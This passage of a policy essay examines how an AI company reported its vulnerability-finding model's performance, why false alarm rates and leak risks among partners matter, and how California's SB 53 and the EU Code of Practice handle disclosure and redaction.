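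The missing false alarm rate affects how dangerous a model is. Suppose a model examines 10,000 pieces of code, of which 100 contain a real flaw, and finds 95 of those. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the sound pieces, it raises 99 false alarms, and about half of its reports are correct. If it wrongly flags 20 per cent, it raises 1,980 false alarms, and fewer than one report in 20 is correct. The company could publish the same 95 successes in both cases. But in the second, an attacker would need skilled people to sort through the reports, so the model would be much less dangerous in an amateur's hands.

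Publishing this rate would have helped outsiders judge which actors could use the model, and therefore how far Anthropic's restrictions were justified. It would not have revealed where the flaws were.

Outside tests had mixed results. According to the essay, the security company Aisle replicated many of the published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. That might mean Mythos was less exceptional than it appeared, although a flaw is easier to find when testers already know where to look. The UK AI Security Institute later counted Mythos Preview among the models with the largest jumps in cyber capability it had recorded. The advance was therefore real, but the examples Anthropic chose were poor evidence of its size.

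The essay also objects that a private company decided whose systems to defend first. Models tend to do best on widely used software because their training data includes so much of it. Mythos on its own was probably weaker on medical devices, industrial controls and the software of regional banks. But an attacker who knew one of those fields well could supply the missing expertise, which 50 large companies would not have. The essay therefore recommends independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and access for academics and specialists.

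Giving more partners access raises the risk of a leak. If each partner independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking what it learned, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40 per cent with 50 partners and 87 per cent with 200. Anthropic could cut off a partner's use of a hosted model, but it could not take back a leaked description of an unrepaired flaw. Publishing overall performance figures is much less risky, so the case for it is stronger than the case for admitting everyone who asks.

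### What California and the European Union require

Governments have begun to require some disclosure. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The table covers the code's chapter on safety and security, which applies to the most capable models.

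| Subject | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" |
| What the public gets | The company's safety framework, and a report on each new model with a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks | Summaries of the safety framework and model reports, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risks |
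| What only officials get | Summaries of the risks from models used inside the company; reports of critical safety incidents | The full framework and model reports; reports of serious incidents |
| What companies may leave out of public documents | Information they need to withhold to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to obey other laws | Information that would weaken safety or security measures, and sensitive commercial information |
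| Outside evaluators | The company must describe how far it used them | Normally required, with exceptions |

Under SB 53, a company that redacts a document before publishing it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also forbids companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

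Redactions are easier to check under the European code than in California, because the EU's AI Office receives the full documents. California officials do not automatically get an unredacted copy of everything a company publishes. The reports they do receive about incidents and internal risks are exempt from the state's public records law.

Both allow a company to withhold commercial secrets as well as dangerous information, so it does not have to argue that publication would help a rival state. If the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's assessment was as commercially sensitive as McCandlish said, neither would have forced Anthropic to publish it.
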